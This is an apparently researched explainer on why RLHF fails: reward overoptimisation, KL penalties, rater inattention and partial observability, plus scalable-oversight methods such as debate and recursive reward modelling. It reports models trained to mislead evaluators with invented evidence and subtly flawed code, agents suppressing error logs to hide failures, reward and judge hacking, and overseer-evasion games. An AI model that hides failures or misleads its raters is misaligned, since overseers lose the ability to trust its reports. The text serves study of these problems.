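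Searching more plans does not change the 9%, because it finds more excellent plans and more overrated ones in the same proportion. Reducing the reward model's errors would raise the figure. If the model overrated only 1 in 10,000 of the ordinary plans, about 91% of top-scoring plans would be excellent. The real figure may be lower than 9%, because an agent looks for the highest score it can find, and the largest errors can produce higher scores than real excellence does.

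A top score is still useful for deciding which plans to show people. Someone who can judge the plans would need to look at about 11 top-scoring ones to find an excellent one, compared with 1,000 chosen at random.

### How overoptimisation looks in training

The four-action example proves that the best fit can fail, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens in practice. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked how the large model scored the results. The large model's labels were correct by definition, so rater mistakes could not explain any decline in its scores.

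The score that the policies were maximising kept rising, while the true reward (the large model's score) rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

$R$ is the gain in true reward over the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and $d$ measures how far the optimised policy $\pi$ has moved from it. The left-hand formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The right-hand formula is for reinforcement learning. Of the four fitted constants, $a$ and $a'$ describe the early gains, and $b$ and $b'$ describe how quickly these turn into losses.

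With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, the true reward under best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at $d = 2$, 1 above its starting value, and is back to that starting value at $d = 4$. Someone watching only the learned reward would see steady progress throughout.

These experiments used models far weaker than current ones, and their fitted constants don't carry over. The shape of the curve has lasted, and Zhu and colleagues interpret it as the same failure of the best fit that they demonstrate in their four-action example.

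### What the KL penalty secures

Exact pessimism is impractical for a neural network, and developers mostly rely on the KL penalty instead. Zhu and colleagues regard such penalties as an approximation to pessimism, because they keep the policy near behaviour that its training data cover. But the penalty measures distance from the reference policy, and the replies people rated may not have come from that policy, because developers often reuse comparisons of replies from other models. A reply can then be typical of the reference policy even though nobody has rated anything like it.

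Rashidinejad and Tian prove that a small KL divergence does not protect against errors in such cases. Their example has three choices, and most of the data concern the best one. A bad choice appears in a single comparison and wins it by chance. Direct preference optimisation and several related methods then shift towards the bad choice. They lose more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 with a probability of at least about 10%, even though the best policy is within a bounded KL divergence of the initial model.

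The penalty also grows slowly as a reply becomes less likely under the reference policy. If a policy always gives one reply, to which the reference policy assigns probability $q$, the penalty is $\beta \ln(1/q)$. Suppose the reply is 100 words long and the reference policy had a one-in-ten chance of choosing each word. Then $q$ is $10^{-100}$, but $\ln(1/q)$ is only 230, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is 23. If the reward model overrates the reply by more than 23 points compared with the alternatives, the policy scores higher by giving it every time, even after the penalty.

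Whether such errors exist depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If their probability falls exponentially with their size, then $\ln(1/q)$ grows in proportion to the error, and a large enough $\beta$ keeps the penalty larger than the error. If it falls more slowly than any exponential, the errors have a *heavy tail*, and some replies have errors that exceed the penalty no matter how large $\beta$ is.

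If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy's learned reward can be meaningless even when its KL divergence from the reference policy is close to zero. Suppose the reward model overrates some reply by 100 million points and the reference policy gives that reply with probability $10^{-10{,}000}$. A policy that gives it once in a million tries raises its average learned reward by 100, with a KL divergence of about 0.02, while the true reward barely changes. Developers clip or rescale learned rewards, which rules out errors of this size, but errors that are large compared with $\beta$ remain possible.

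Song and colleagues also point out that a policy can have a KL divergence below 2 from the reference policy even if it gives a certain reply one time in ten, and $e^{20}$ (roughly 485 million) times as often as the reference policy does. An error in the reward for that reply would hardly affect the reward model's average accuracy on the reference policy's replies, but it would affect a tenth of the new policy's replies.

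Their main result is that direct preference optimisation, which works on a fixed set of comparisons, applies its penalty only to the replies in that set. In an example with three possible replies, the reference policy only ever gives two. If the method's implicit reward is within 0.01 of the true reward for both of these, and $\beta$ is 0.1, that error is enough to lower the probability of each by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. The missing 10% goes to the third reply, which nobody has rated.

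Reinforcement learning does not have this weakness, because it computes the penalty on replies sampled from the current policy. Any probability on the third reply would make the penalty infinite. Song and colleagues prove that direct preference optimisation needs data that cover every possible policy, while reinforcement learning with a bounded learned reward needs data that cover only the policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

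They also added a penalty on freshly sampled replies to direct preference optimisation and tested it on summarising. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49, and the share of comparisons it won, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 44% to 50.5%. (They call methods that sample from the current policy "online", but nobody rated these new samples, so this is not online feedback.)

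Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that plain best-fitting estimates are good enough, without pessimism, when the KL penalty is counted as part of the goal. This holds both with a fixed dataset that covers the best policy and with repeated rounds of labelling. With true rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under this goal never gives a reply more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the reference policy. The example of Zhu and colleagues has no such limit because it has no penalty, so the agent can choose the same action every time.

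At $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is about 22,000, so a reply that the reference policy gives once in a billion tries can reach a probability of at most about 1 in 45,000, however excellent it is. This approach therefore also misses excellent behaviour that is far from familiar, in this case because the definition of the goal excludes it. Lowering $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy, but the error bound that Wu and colleagues give for repeated labelling grows in proportion to $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$.

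### Asking again as the policy changes

Online feedback addresses the problem directly by having people rate what the current policy does. In the four-action example, the agent starts choosing $a_1$ after the unlucky comparison. If people then compare $a_1$ with $a_3$, $a_1$ loses 71% of the time, and the error in the first weight soon disappears. Online feedback tends to correct overestimates in this way because the policy chooses the overrated behaviour and people then see it.

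Wu and colleagues analyse a simple version. In each round, the current policy and the reference policy each reply to a prompt, and a person picks the better reply. The method then refits the reward model to all comparisons so far and uses it to compute a new policy. The total shortfall, measured against the penalised goal, grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles the bound on the total, so the bound on the average per round falls about 500-fold.

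Huang and colleagues add that, when feedback is collected over repeated rounds, the better a policy does on the penalised goal, the better its replies cover those of the best policy. Feedback on a good policy therefore also helps to find a better one. Their example of nearly equal options shows that this fails without the penalty. Both results are theorems about idealised learners, and their constants become enormous when the penalty is weak.

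Errors in a reward model are harder to correct when it scores behaviour too low. If it wrongly gives a good plan a low score, the policy avoids the plan, so raters don't see it and can't correct the score. Many algorithms therefore use *optimism* while they collect feedback, adding a bonus to the scores of poorly covered behaviour so that the agent tries it. Optimism is the reverse of pessimism, and an agent may need both. Behaviour that might be excellent is worth showing to a rater, but that possibility doesn't justify releasing a policy that relies on the behaviour before somebody has rated it.

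Testing a behaviour in the world may be dangerous or take months. Designers can instead generate trajectories in a simulator and have people rate this *hypothetical behaviour* before any agent acts on it. For example, a person could rate a simulated robot driving down a staircase without putting a real robot at risk. People can also rate behaviour that the current policy avoids. However, the ratings depend on the accuracy of the simulation. If it leaves out a side effect, people will rate the simulated trajectory correctly, but the real one would be different.

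### Choosing what to ask

People can compare only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so the choice of pairs matters. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose difference in features is least covered by the comparisons so far. In their example, the many comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ have settled how much the second feature matters, so the best next comparison also tests the first, such as $a_2$ against $a_4$. Twenty comparisons of that pair would reduce the chance of choosing a bad action from 27% to about 1.4%. Christiano and colleagues had the same aim when they chose clips on which their reward models disagreed.

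Choosing by coverage assumes that every answer is equally informative. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops this assumption and models the log-odds of choosing the better option as $m\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward and $m$ is the attention the rater gives to it. Bradley-Terry is the case where $m$ is the same for every comparison. The full model also has a term for habits, such as a preference for familiar formats.

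The information in one answer is proportional to $m^2$, so a rater who is half as attentive has to give about four times as many answers. Suppose two options differ by 1 and we want to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's bound, this takes at least 4 answers at $m = 1$ and at least 325 at $m = 0.1$.

An even split of answers can therefore mean that two options are equally good, or that they differ greatly in a way that raters rarely notice. The reward model treats both cases as a tie. A method that selects near-ties may also use its questions on pairs where raters notice almost nothing. Xing concludes that choosing better questions cannot make up for raters' inattention unless it changes how attentive they are.

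Uneven attention can even produce a wrong ranking when a majority of raters get each pair right. In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B and A to C by narrow margins, say 52.5% each, but prefer B to C by 62% because that difference is easier to see. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are then about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, so an agent trained on them would prefer B. Collecting more answers with the same pattern would not correct the ranking.

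Response times may help to separate real ties from differences that people have missed. Xing analysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single answer gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times varied with it, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. The task was much simpler than comparing two plans, though, and a rater who overlooks a flaw completely may answer quickly.

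If raters cannot detect the relevant difference at all, $m$ is zero and their answers do not depend on which option is better. Xing proves that no number of such answers can guarantee a lower error rate than guessing. Online feedback and well-chosen questions can show people any new behaviour, but this closes the gap in coverage only if people can tell whether the behaviour is good.

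## What happens when people rate behaviour they cannot judge

Suppose now that people have seen plenty of what the agent does, and that their ratings of it are wrong in a consistent direction.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Random mistakes largely average out over many comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A is truly better than B by 1 point, raters pick A 73% of the time. A's share of the votes will typically be off by 4 or 5 percentage points after 100 comparisons, and by about half a point after 10,000. Applying the formula in reverse then gives a difference close to 1. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the general result that if raters see everything and make only this kind of mistake, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every trajectory, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

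Now suppose B has a confident tone that makes every rater overvalue it by 1.5 points. B then looks 0.5 points better than A, so raters pick A only 38% of the time. A has a 13% chance of winning a majority of 10 comparisons, and a less than 1% chance of winning a majority of 100.

Shared mistakes can also average out over all possible behaviour and still inflate the rating of the behaviour an agent picks. Suppose there are 10,000 plans whose quality varies normally with a standard deviation of 1, and raters' errors average zero, vary just as much as quality and are unrelated to it. The top-rated plan will appear to be about 5.4 standard deviations above average. On average, half of that is error, so its true quality is about 2.7, compared with 3.85 for the best plan. If the errors vary three times as much as quality does, the top-rated plan's true quality falls to about 1.2, which is still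 better than a random plan but only about a tenth of its apparent quality.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF exploits such mistakes. It used tasks with known right answers to track people's approval separately from actual correctness. Its two models, 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, are small and old by current standards.

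In the question-answering task, each question was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and had two possible answers. The model picked one and argued for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for it, 34 on average.

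The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model, fitted to people's evaluations of answers and arguments. The other used a general reward model, fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two replies.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to questions, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Those judging programs could run the code and write their own tests. No evaluator knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

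| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

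Laziness doesn't explain the higher error rates either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming), so a few gullible people don't account for the averages. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

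Wen and colleagues also read the outputs and the evaluators' comments, and found that the trained model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible evidence, some of it invented. Its wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious faults that people look for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

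This can happen without any intention to deceive. Training strengthened whatever earned a high reward, and outputs with hidden mistakes earned more than those with visible ones.

### How far the experiment reaches

Three minutes is far too short for most people to read a passage of several thousand words, and the people who set the correct answers did not face this limit. The experiment shows what happens when judges have too little time. It is only indirect evidence about work that nobody could judge with any amount of time, which would be difficult to test because nobody would know the right answers. Hurried judgement is common in practice. According to Wen and colleagues, developers often rely on anonymous, untrained users who may spend about a minute on a rating.

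The programming reward is easier to criticise because it used no human ratings, as there were too few to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, slightly below the correlation between evaluators (0.63) and above the correlation between their verdicts and true correctness (0.49). But a developer with 34 tests for each problem would probably use all of them.

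The results with the general reward do not separate the evaluation gap from poor feedback coverage. Training on comparisons of everyday chatbot replies may not prepare a reward model to judge arguments about a long passage, so it could have gone wrong because the material was unfamiliar. But that alone would have given human evaluators no reason to make the same mistakes, and their approval rose by 9.4 points.

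As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on true correctness and tested them on 160 of the original 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, which suggests that the models could improve and that the training code worked. Approval of wrong outputs rose much less than before. The imperfect reward therefore seems mainly responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

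The numbers may not apply to current models. A stronger model produces fewer wrong outputs for people to approve, but its remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot.

Looking inside the model did not solve the problem. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs, then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise those programs. The probe scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. When Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. A model deliberately trained to produce flaws may therefore be a poor test case for methods meant to catch flaws that arise by accident.

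### When people see only part of what happened

An agent's work often happens out of sight. Lang and colleagues analyse a rater who sees only a log file, a summary or a video, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the behaviour accordingly. They define the apparent return of a trajectory $\tau$ as

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o)\, G(\tau').$$

Here $o$ is what the rater sees of $\tau$, $B(\tau' \mid o)$ is the probability the rater gives to $\tau'$ having happened, and $G(\tau')$ is the true return of $\tau'$. If a given trajectory always looks the same to the rater, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$. That policy may not have the highest average true return, even if the rater reasons sensibly from the evidence.

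In one of their examples, an agent installs software. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case failure subtracts 6, because the user dislikes hidden failures. The log shows a successful CUDA installation whether or not the agent suppresses error messages. But if the installation fails and the agent has suppressed the error message, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers.

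If the attempt succeeds half the time, a rater who sees no mention of CUDA in the log thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped and that it hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1 in total and a hidden failure is worth −5, so the rater's expected value for this log is −2.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
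| Try CUDA with error messages suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The second policy uses normal logging, and its value is the average of 11 for a success and −4 for a visible failure. The third policy suppresses the messages, which makes a failure look like −2 when it is really worth −5. RLHF selects the third policy because it looks a full point better than the second, even though it is worth half a point less.

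A more suspicious rater would fix this case. If $r$ is the extra cost of hiding a failure, the agent prefers normal logging once the rater thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above $5/(5+r)$. This threshold is 83% when $r = 1$ and 20% when $r = 20$.

But a suspicious rater can also lead RLHF to select a worse policy. Suppose the CUDA attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, so that stopping is the best policy, and the rater is 90% sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure. Stopping is still worth 1, but the rater now values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly because the log hides nothing. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, since the rater values it more highly than stopping.

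Lang and colleagues call the two failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. In deceptive inflation, the policy raises its apparent value, and people overestimate its real value by more. In overjustification, the policy gives up some real value so that people underestimate it less. A doctoral student with an hour to meet her adviser could overjustify by spending all of it describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

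Their main theorem is that these are the only ways for such training to go wrong. Let $Q(\pi)$ be a policy's expected true return and $Q_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average apparent return. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which people overestimate its trajectories and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

$$Q_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = Q(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

If RLHF selects a policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger for the selected policy than for the best one. So people overestimate the selected policy more or underestimate it less.

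The theorem assumes that the rater does not know the agent's policy. A rater who knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly could work out its true value without watching anything. Real raters are also less consistent than those in the theory, and Lang and colleagues expect this to worsen the problem. They confirmed the predicted thresholds in simulations with artificial raters, but the simulations do not measure how often the failures occur in practice. As evidence that the failures do occur, Lang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators could in principle see the whole passage but had no time to read it.

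### Crediting a rating to what the rater believed

A misleading rating can still be useful if the developer knows what the rater believed. OpenAI's robot hand only appeared to grasp a ball, but evaluators approved of its behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating their approval as approval of grasping, which is what they thought they saw. The agent would then learn that people want it to grasp the ball.

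In this model, a person values a trajectory by a weighted sum of its features. Their ratings depend on the features they believe are present, while the true return depends on the features that are actually present. Suppose a rater cares only about whether a robot grasps a ball and whether it scratches the table. She gives 1 point to a clip in which she believes it grasped the ball without scratching the table, and −1 to a clip in which she believes it did both. Grasping must then be worth 1 and scratching −2. If the robot in the first clip missed the ball and scratched the table out of view, the method assigns that clip −2 despite her rating of 1.

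This works only if the rater's beliefs are varied enough. If she never believed that a robot had scratched the table, her ratings would contain no information about scratches. The general condition is that the true features of every possible trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the features that raters believed they saw in some clips. When that holds, knowing their beliefs correctly is enough to recover the true return exactly.

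It does not hold in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings determine only an average of the returns for the two cases. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, a return of 11 for each fits the ratings as well as 1 without suppression and 21 with it. An agent trained on the second pair of returns would suppress error messages even though the developer had modelled the rater correctly.

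Lang and colleagues tried this kind of correction in four simulated versions of their installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF found a suboptimal policy in all four. The corrected method found the best policy in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because the ratings had not determined the answer. The raters were artificial, and the learning method was given their exact beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return, but only for cases in which knowing the beliefs exactly would leave no ambiguity about the return.

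Nobody knows exactly what a real person believes. Lang and Forré show that a more flexible model of those beliefs can sometimes replace the true one, and suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models. Their proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments. It also requires a reliable way to tell which features each trajectory actually has. A simulator can provide this for a robot hand because it records where the ball is. For a long mathematical argument, the relevant feature may be whether the argument is correct, and a developer who could detect that would have little need to infer it from a rater's mistakes.

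### What raters believe about the agent's abilities

People can see a trajectory clearly and still give unhelpful ratings because they misjudge the agent's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a long road well away from it. A rater who watches a successful trip on each road may prefer the short one. A car trained on that preference will take the cliff road, and may go over the edge if it steers imperfectly.

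The preference that is right for a perfect driver is wrong for a clumsy one. Dandekar and colleagues therefore argue that raters should judge an action by what this agent is likely to do next. Ideally, raters would assume the agent will be about as good as training on the available comparisons can make it, rather than perfect.

They also bound the damage from a wrong belief. Suppose a rater misjudges the long-run value of one action in one situation by $\delta$. Then

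$$Q(\pi_\delta) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_{\text{best}}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\pi_\delta$ is the policy trained on that rater's preferences, $\pi_{\text{best}}$ is the policy trained under the ideal belief, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each later step counts for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a misjudgement of 1 point can cost at most 10. The proof assumes preferences without random errors and an agent that obeys all of them in a small, fully listed set of situations.

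In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent sometimes moved at random, and an artificial rater assumed a rate for these random moves. The table gives the average return after training.

| Random moves the rater assumed | Agent actually makes 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
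| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, which did better when the rater believed it was perfect. For agents with more random moves, results differed only modestly between a rater who believed the agent was perfect and one who knew the truth.

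The left-hand column matters most for an agent that is better than its raters expect. A perfect agent earned 7.92 when the rater knew it was perfect, but only 1.71 when the rater expected 30% of its moves to be random. Raters who underestimate an agent teach it to take precautions it doesn't need.

Real people's preferences also depend on such beliefs. In a driving simulator study, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a car driving well, others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a control group neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster and a more cautious trip, both legal. The researchers analysed 138 of the 259 participants after excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups.

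People who had seen the crashes preferred caution more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Dandekar and colleagues did not train a car on these preferences, so we don't know whether correcting people's beliefs would have made the car drive better.

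They recommend telling raters about the agent's known limitations and, when feedback is online, regularly showing them what the current policy can do. Both take little effort. But if one short video can shift people's ratings, a badly chosen one can shift them in the wrong direction. A developer can also only correct raters' beliefs about an agent if somebody knows what it can do, and that is hardest to find out when people cannot evaluate its behaviour.

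### Rating after seeing the outcome

People who cannot predict the consequences of a plan may still recognise a bad consequence when they see one. *Hindsight feedback* therefore shows raters the plan's outcome, either simulated or predicted by a model, before they rate it.

A second installation task from Lang and colleagues shows how this could help. The agent can install NumPy, a mathematics package, or skip it. A success earns 5 points, a failure loses 1 and the agent succeeds half the time, so trying earns 2 points on average. Normal logging reports only failures, so a success looks the same as not trying. The agent can choose detailed logging, but a success then earns 1 point less because the user dislikes long logs.

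If the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means success, skipping the installation looks worth 4.5, so the agent does nothing. If the rater is only 10% sure, skipping looks worth 0.5, so the agent tries the installation with detailed logging, which both is and looks worth 1.5. Now suppose the rater first watches a simulated user try to start a program that runs only if NumPy was installed successfully. Skipping then looks worth 0 and trying with normal logging looks worth 2, so the agent learns the best policy regardless of how much the rater trusts a silent log.

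The same demonstration would not fix the CUDA example. A program that needs CUDA fails to start whether the agent tried to install CUDA and hid the failure or never tried, so the rater cannot tell which happened. Showing the outcome helps only if it differs between the behaviours the rater needs to distinguish.

The control experiment by Wen and colleagues provides some indirect evidence for judging by results. When they rewarded programs for passing every test, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But these rewards came from reliable automated tests, so the experiment shows little about how well people would judge simulated outcomes. In question answering, rewarding only the correct choice did not improve the model's explanations, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. An agent trained on outcomes can get better at its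 task without its reasoning becoming easier to check.

The main objection to hindsight feedback is that, like any rating of simulated behaviour, it depends on an accurate simulation. If the agent, or a model that makes the same mistakes, predicts the consequences, training can favour plans whose predicted outcomes are better than the real ones. More detailed simulations reduce such errors but also give raters more to read, and a rater with three minutes may miss the important part.

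Raters can misjudge a plan by its outcome even when the simulation is accurate, because a reckless plan sometimes works. If the car has a one-in-ten chance of going over the cliff, about nine in ten raters will see it arrive early and undamaged. Showing each rater many runs would reveal this risk, but a one-in-a-million disaster would still almost never appear.

Rewarding outcomes also favours actions that change what the rater will later see. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer approval given before the outcome is known, which requires people to judge in advance whether an action is a good idea.

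## Extending human judgement with AI assistance and automatic checks

When people can't judge an agent's work, AI systems can help by reading material that raters don't have time to read and looking for flaws. Some checks need no human judgement. Researchers call this approach *scalable oversight* because they hope it will keep working as agents become more capable.

### Recursive reward modelling

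Leike and colleagues proposed training AI assistants in stages. People first train an agent $A_1$ by ordinary reward modelling, on a task they can judge unaided. With help from $A_1$, they then evaluate a second agent, $A_2$, on a harder task and train it on those ratings. $A_2$ helps them evaluate $A_3$, and so on.

One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A rater would have to read a whole novel to give one rating, which is far too slow for training. So assistants summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so they can train an assistant to do it. The rater then scores the novel using the assistants' reports.

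The assistants have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot is copied from another book, the ratings will include no penalty for copying, and training may push the novelist towards it. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to evaluate and another could look for omissions.

Errors must also not grow from level to level. Suppose each level adds an error of size $\varepsilon$ and passes on the error of the level below, multiplied by $c$:

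$$e_k = \varepsilon + c\,e_{k-1}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, the total stays below $2\varepsilon$ however many levels there are, but with $c = 1.5$ it reaches about $113\varepsilon$ at the tenth level. A value of $c$ above 1 is plausible. For example, missing one plot hole in a summary is a small mistake, but an AI novelist trained on such summaries may learn to fill its books with plot holes of that kind.

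Leike and colleagues think one could argue, by something like mathematical induction, that the whole hierarchy is aligned if reward modelling works at each level and the errors stay bounded. They left open whether the errors do stay bounded. They suggest using several agents at once, or training agents to look for mistakes, so that small errors shrink as they move up the hierarchy.

### Critique and debate as rewards

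A helper can also argue with the agent. In *critique*, one AI system points out flaws in another's work, and in *debate*, two systems argue against each other before a judge. Many experiments test only whether this helps the judge reach the right answer. To use critique or debate for training, developers make the judge's verdict the reward, so an answer gets a high reward only if the judge still accepts it after the objections. Since errors are easier to confirm than to find, a critic could stop an agent from being rewarded for mistakes the judge would have missed alone.

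*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how accurate such rewards would be. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, called *consultancy*, had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known right answers.

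The measure was macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone (proposer, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
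| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |

The two small changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the agent to produce more like it.

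In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, the share fell to between 16% and 31%, because the model tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

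Debate helped when the critic was a better evaluator than the judge and the judge was willing to check what the critic said. The general claim that evaluation is easier than generation did not predict where debate would help, because all the proposers, including those in the failed pairings, were better at checking solutions than at producing them.

In the successful pairings, a single critique was nearly always enough to settle the verdict. Judges who read only the opening statements agreed with judges who read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The single-critique method therefore needs fewer resources than a full debate, at least for labelling.

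Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and both tasks have answers that a computer can check. Elasky and colleagues also did not train anything on the labels. Training on them would reward an agent for finding wrong solutions that get past both critic and judge, so the labels could become less accurate as training went on.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debate as the training reward. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which replaces human raters with a model.) One policy learned to play both debaters, and a smaller model with fixed weights picked the winner. Reward hacking here means that the judge's verdicts become less accurate during training, and the study found less of it with debate. A fixed judge makes this a hard test, because it can't learn to correct any weakness the debaters discover.

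Without a critic, this kind of training can go wrong even when the judge is at least as capable as the policy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies to win the approval of a model judge in 12 combinations of policy and judge. Approval rose in all 11 combinations for which the researchers recorded it, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average. When they rewarded correct answers instead, one of the two policies gained 5.4 points, so it could improve. The other gained 2.2 points, which could be chance.

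### Oversight across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a weaker model fares as overseer of a stronger one. They set up four games between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to get around it. Many models played both roles, and the researchers gave each one an Elo rating for each role. The chance that a Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ is then

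$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

They plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. A 400-point gap in general ability means that users would prefer the stronger model's reply about 91% of the time. They estimated how often oversight would succeed across such a gap from the fitted lines.

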